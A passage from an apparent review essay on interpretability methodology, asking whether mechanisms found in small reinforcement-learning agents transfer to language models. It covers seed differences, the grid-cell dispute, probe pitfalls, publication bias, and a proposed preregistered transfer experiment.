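The five studies of agents in the table also overlap, so they amount to fewer than five independent tests. The two Sokoban studies used the same architecture and collection of levels, and they share an author. Fang and Rajan based their branching mazes on the same mouse experiment as Halvagal and colleagues did.

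### Differences between seeds

Changing only the random starting weights is about the smallest change a researcher can make to a network's training, but it can noticeably change what the network learns. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten copies each of two small image classifiers and the larger AlexNet. They compared the copies using RSA with a squared correlation, which gives the share of the variation in one network's distances that another's account for.

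Copies were very similar in their first layers and diverged in later ones. Shared variation fell as low as 44% for one of the small designs (a correlation of about 0.66), 71% for the other and 62% for AlexNet. These differences were about as large as those between networks trained on separate sets of images from the same categories. Accuracy did not reflect them, since the ten copies of the least consistent design all scored between 84.4% and 85.9%.

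The copies were more alike in how they arranged categories than in how they arranged individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues compared the average position of each category, the shared variation in the least consistent design rose from 44% to 88%. Halvagal and colleagues also averaged over many pairs of places, so their contrast between DQN and PPO may be more stable than the individual distances behind it. The contrast also reappeared when they retrained both agents on a smaller maze. But the main experiment used only one network of each kind, so it can't show how much of the contrast's size comes from the seeds.

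Internal differences between the classifiers grew as training improved their performance. Language models seem to show the opposite trend in their outputs. In *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, Smith, Reddy and Schwab trained versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in seed, data order or choice of data, and found that their predictions became more alike over training. Networks can make increasingly similar predictions without becoming more similar inside, so comparing outputs can't replace comparing internal structure.

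Copies of a model trained from different random seeds have very few individual neurons in common. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five copies of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of text. They found each neuron's best match in each of the other copies and averaged the correlations. They called a neuron universal if this average was more than 0.5 higher than the same average computed with randomly rotated layers. Only 1.23% of neurons passed in the medium-sized GPT-2 and 4.16% in the small one. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary. They chose copies of one model trained on the same data to get a rough upper limit on the share of universal neurons to expect among models that differ more.

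The copies may share more than 1–4% of what they represent, because a feature can be a direction in activation space instead of a single neuron. McCann found much more agreement between copies of Pythia-70m after rotating them. Universal neurons were also usually easy to interpret. One, for example, responds when the previous token contains a comma. Researchers who concentrate on the neurons they can interpret may therefore pick the ones most likely to recur, and overestimate how much of a network recurs across copies.

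### The dispute over grid cells

Grid cells are neurons found in rats and other mammals. Each one fires at many places as the animal moves, and these places form a hexagonal pattern across the floor. Several groups trained artificial networks to do path integration, which means tracking position from one's own movements, and reported units with similar patterns. Brains and networks seemed to have converged on the same solution.

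In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete disputed this. They found that recurrent networks trained on path integration almost always learn the task but almost never develop grid-like units. Such units appeared only when researchers had chosen and fine-tuned the networks' target outputs to produce them. Even then, the units lacked key properties of real grid cells.

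An earlier paper on the other side, *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020), reported grid cells in several kinds of network, including one without memory that navigated by sight. But its own results depended on the training settings. In a recurrent network, hexagonal patterns appeared only with a low learning rate and a strict limit on the size of the gradients. At higher learning rates, the patterns became four-sided.

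Defenders of the original results replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory specifies when grid cells should and shouldn't appear, so networks trained under other conditions are no evidence against it. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues then concluded in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023) that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks. Schaeffer and others later published a rejoinder to the defenders, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of grid-cell theories, cites both the reply and the rejoinder.

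Both sides can accept that grid cells appear under some settings and not others. They disagree about whether the favourable settings follow from the task and the brain, or whether researchers chose them because they gave the expected pattern. The first view is reasonable if researchers used the theory to fix the conditions before running any networks, but much weaker if they chose the conditions after seeing which networks worked.

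Searching through settings can make a rare property look common. If a property appears under 10% of settings and a researcher tries 20 of them, the chance of finding it at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Other groups may then copy the successful setting and find the property every time. Their successes show that the result is reproducible, but not that the task requires the property.

Fang and Rajan partly guarded against this by changing their settings afterwards. When they doubled the number of layers from three to six, the agent still formed a branching map of its tree mazes, but in the middle layers. The first layer, which had shown the map in the smaller network, became disorganised.

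### Probes and the questions behind them

A probe is trained to predict only the variable a researcher has chosen, and it can use any activations that help. The 2024 study of a Sokoban agent suggested that the agent's plan was mainly about boxes, because edits based on a probe rarely redirected the agent's own steps.

Taufeeque and colleagues later edited the path channels directly and redirected the agent's steps in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% using the probe. Even the higher figure is probably too low, because it includes moments when the agent was pushing a box and these channels had no effect. For boxes, direct editing worked in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% using the probe. The researchers explain that the probes had also relied on channels that were only correlated with the plan. The agent's plan for its own steps mattered more than the probe results had suggested.

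Methods that don't start from a chosen variable can also mislead. A common automated test of sparse autoencoders generates a verbal explanation for each feature and checks how well the explanation predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that features from transformers with random weights scored similarly to features from a trained one. A random network preserves some of the structure in its input text, and an autoencoder can find it. If an agent and a language model both have interpretable features, researchers still need to test untrained copies of both before attributing those features to training.

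### Descriptions that fit too much

The looser a description is, the more networks it fits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead fish, collects examples of explanations that researchers could have found in almost any network. In exhaustive studies of toy networks, researchers found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, and some explanations also fitted random networks. Other work showed that causal abstraction, a family of methods for matching a network to an algorithm, can produce explanations for random networks in general.

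A loose description can create a match between real agents, as the term "value function" shows. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the path channels in their Sokoban agent resemble a value function. The channels don't give longer routes a lower value, so they don't qualify if a value function has to estimate future reward. They do qualify if the term covers any set of numbers that helps a network choose, but by that definition most networks that make choices have a value function.

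They also call the agent a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself pursues a goal by internal reasoning, because of this learned value function and the planning process. The label may be justified for this agent, but applying it to a language model too wouldn't show that the two share a mechanism, because very different processes can meet the definition.

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) shows the benefit of asking narrower questions. Wilam compared two language models for code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam looked for neurons that were always active when the construct appeared in code, but not when its keyword appeared elsewhere, such as in a comment. Constructs with a larger share of these neurons in one model tended to have a larger share in the other, with rank correlations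 of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. However, the share peaked around layers 17–19 in Qwen and layers 6–7 in DeepSeek.

Whether these two models share circuits therefore depends on whether we mean the circuits' content or their location. The claim that both networks build a map needs to be made more precise in a similar way. We can check a description by trying to think of a network that could do the task without fitting it. For example, an agent that memorised the correct turn at each junction would not fit "computes the direction to the goal". If we can't think of such a network, the description may add little beyond the fact that the network can do the task.

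### Failures that nobody publishes

Suppose ten groups look for the same mechanism in ten agents, three find it, and only those three publish. Readers see three successes out of three and calculate that at most 63% of agents lack the mechanism, although 70% of the tested agents lacked it.

Selection can also happen within a paper. Fang and Rajan write that they tried to decode a variety of variables from their agent and discuss in the main text only those they could decode well. This is normal practice, but it means readers learn much more about what the agent represents than about what it doesn't, and comparing the agent with a language model requires knowing both.

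Publishing predictions before running an experiment makes failures harder to hide. In 2026, a researcher tested the hypothesis that a transformer represents a feature if, and only if, it needs the feature to predict the next token. The hypothesis had mostly fitted earlier results from small transformers trained on Othello games, Bach's music and other sequences. The researcher put predictions for two new kinds of data in a public repository before training the models, and later described the outcome in a blog post.

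The first was about paths through 8-by-8 mazes. Continuing a path requires the current square and the goal but not the starting square, so the starting square should have been hard to decode from the model late in the path. The researcher had allowed a probe to score up to 0.10 more on the trained model than on an untrained one, but the difference was 0.15.

The researcher then weakened the hypothesis to allow that attention might copy parts of the input forward whether or not the model needs them, while the model would still compute features only if they were useful. In the next test, on web server logs, the model retained the size category of the first request in a session, as the revised hypothesis predicted. The hypothesis also predicted that the model would not keep a running count of large responses, but a probe for this count scored 0.29 higher on the trained model than on an untrained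 one. The difference was still 0.22 after the researcher controlled for position in the session.

Both predictions that a feature would be absent failed. The post counts two successes for the idea that attention copies inputs forward, but that idea came from the maze result, so only the web-server test was a real prediction. The models had at most 13 million parameters, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Even so, they are a reason for caution when comparing agents with language models, because if networks often represent things they don't need, finding the same feature in both doesn't show that both use it.

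Without the published thresholds, the researcher could also have presented the final hypothesis as the original one, with all the data supporting it.

### When a few cases are enough

One network is enough to show that something is possible. For example, Bush and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to plan without a built-in simulator, and a single convincing case would establish that.

A few very different systems can be better evidence for a general claim than many similar ones. Suppose one hypothesis is that every network that does a task must have a certain mechanism, and the alternative is that each design has a 10% chance of producing it. If two unrelated designs both have the mechanism, that result is 100 times as likely under the first hypothesis (1 / (0.1 × 0.1)). If five copies of one design have it, and copies always agree, the result is only 10 times as likely. Agents and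 language models differ in almost everything, which is the best argument for taking similarities between them seriously.

However, the argument depends on the 10% figure. A loose description such as "represents which places are close together" might have a 90% chance of matching any competent network. Two matches would then favour the first hypothesis by a factor of only about 1.2. The argument also requires the similarity to arise independently, not because both networks were given the same maze.

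One causal result can also show more than many correlations. Taufeeque and colleagues could change the Sokoban agent's action in 99.7% of 10,000 cases by editing the channels that pass the next move to its output. These edits and their changes to the agent's kernels reveal more about how it works than accurate probes in a dozen more agents would.

A causal result in one agent makes the mechanism more certain, but it doesn't show how common the mechanism is. To support the claim that it transfers to language models, researchers would need causal evidence for the same mechanism in one, and they don't have it for any agent in the table. The record of small transformers is encouraging for some findings but includes failures, even though those networks were much closer to language models than most agents are.

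### A sound test of transfer

A good test would start with a finding in a small agent that is specific enough to be proved false in a language model. One suitable candidate is Fang and Rajan's proposal that their agent crosses a grid by computing the direction to the goal. If they are right, rotating the represented direction by 90° should rotate the agent's next move by 90°. Researchers running the test would publish this prediction before training anything, along with a threshold for success, such as the intended turn in at least half of cases.

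They would train four groups of small networks on the same grids:

| | Learns by copying optimal moves | Learns from reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Transformer** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Recurrent network** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Differences between the rows would come from the architecture, and differences between the columns from the objective. Wilam used the same kind of design to separate the effects of model and programming language, but had only two models and so couldn't tell whether architecture, data or starting weights caused the differences between them. The maze-study researchers would control all of these except the one they were varying.

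Twelve seeds in each group would lower the bound to 22% if every network had the mechanism. This is feasible, since Fang and Rajan needed about an hour on two GPUs to train each grid network. At that rate, 48 networks would take about 100 GPU-hours, though learning from reward would probably take longer. The report should include every seed, even those that never learned the task. Networks that solved the mazes without representing the direction to the goal would be the most informative, because they would show that the task doesn't require that representation.

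The language models would read the same records of exploration as text, with new names for the places in each grid. Researchers would choose several prompt formats in advance, because the format affected Halvagal and colleagues' results in Qwen. They would include only grids that a model can solve, and test some models before and after reinforcement learning. They would then run the same probes and 90° intervention as in the small networks.

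Several baselines would help rule out simpler explanations. Untrained copies of the networks would show how much of the result comes from the architecture and the input. Records with shuffled steps, which no longer describe any grid, would show whether the layout matters. Random changes of the same size would show how easily any disturbance alters a move. If the researchers also compared the networks' geometry, they would need to calibrate the similarity scores.

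If the small networks passed and the language models failed, the finding would not have transferred, even if a probe could read the direction in both. If only the transformers passed, including the language models, the likely cause would be their shared architecture. If every group passed, including the language models, researchers would have good evidence that this finding transfers, though not that others do.

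Language models would remain the weak point because researchers can't train a dozen large ones from scratch. Even if five families all passed, the bound would be 45% at best, and higher if their training data overlapped. The researchers could learn more from a small sample by setting one family aside until they had fixed every detail of the analysis. Wilam proposes a similar next step, testing whether the patterns found in two models predict those in a third.
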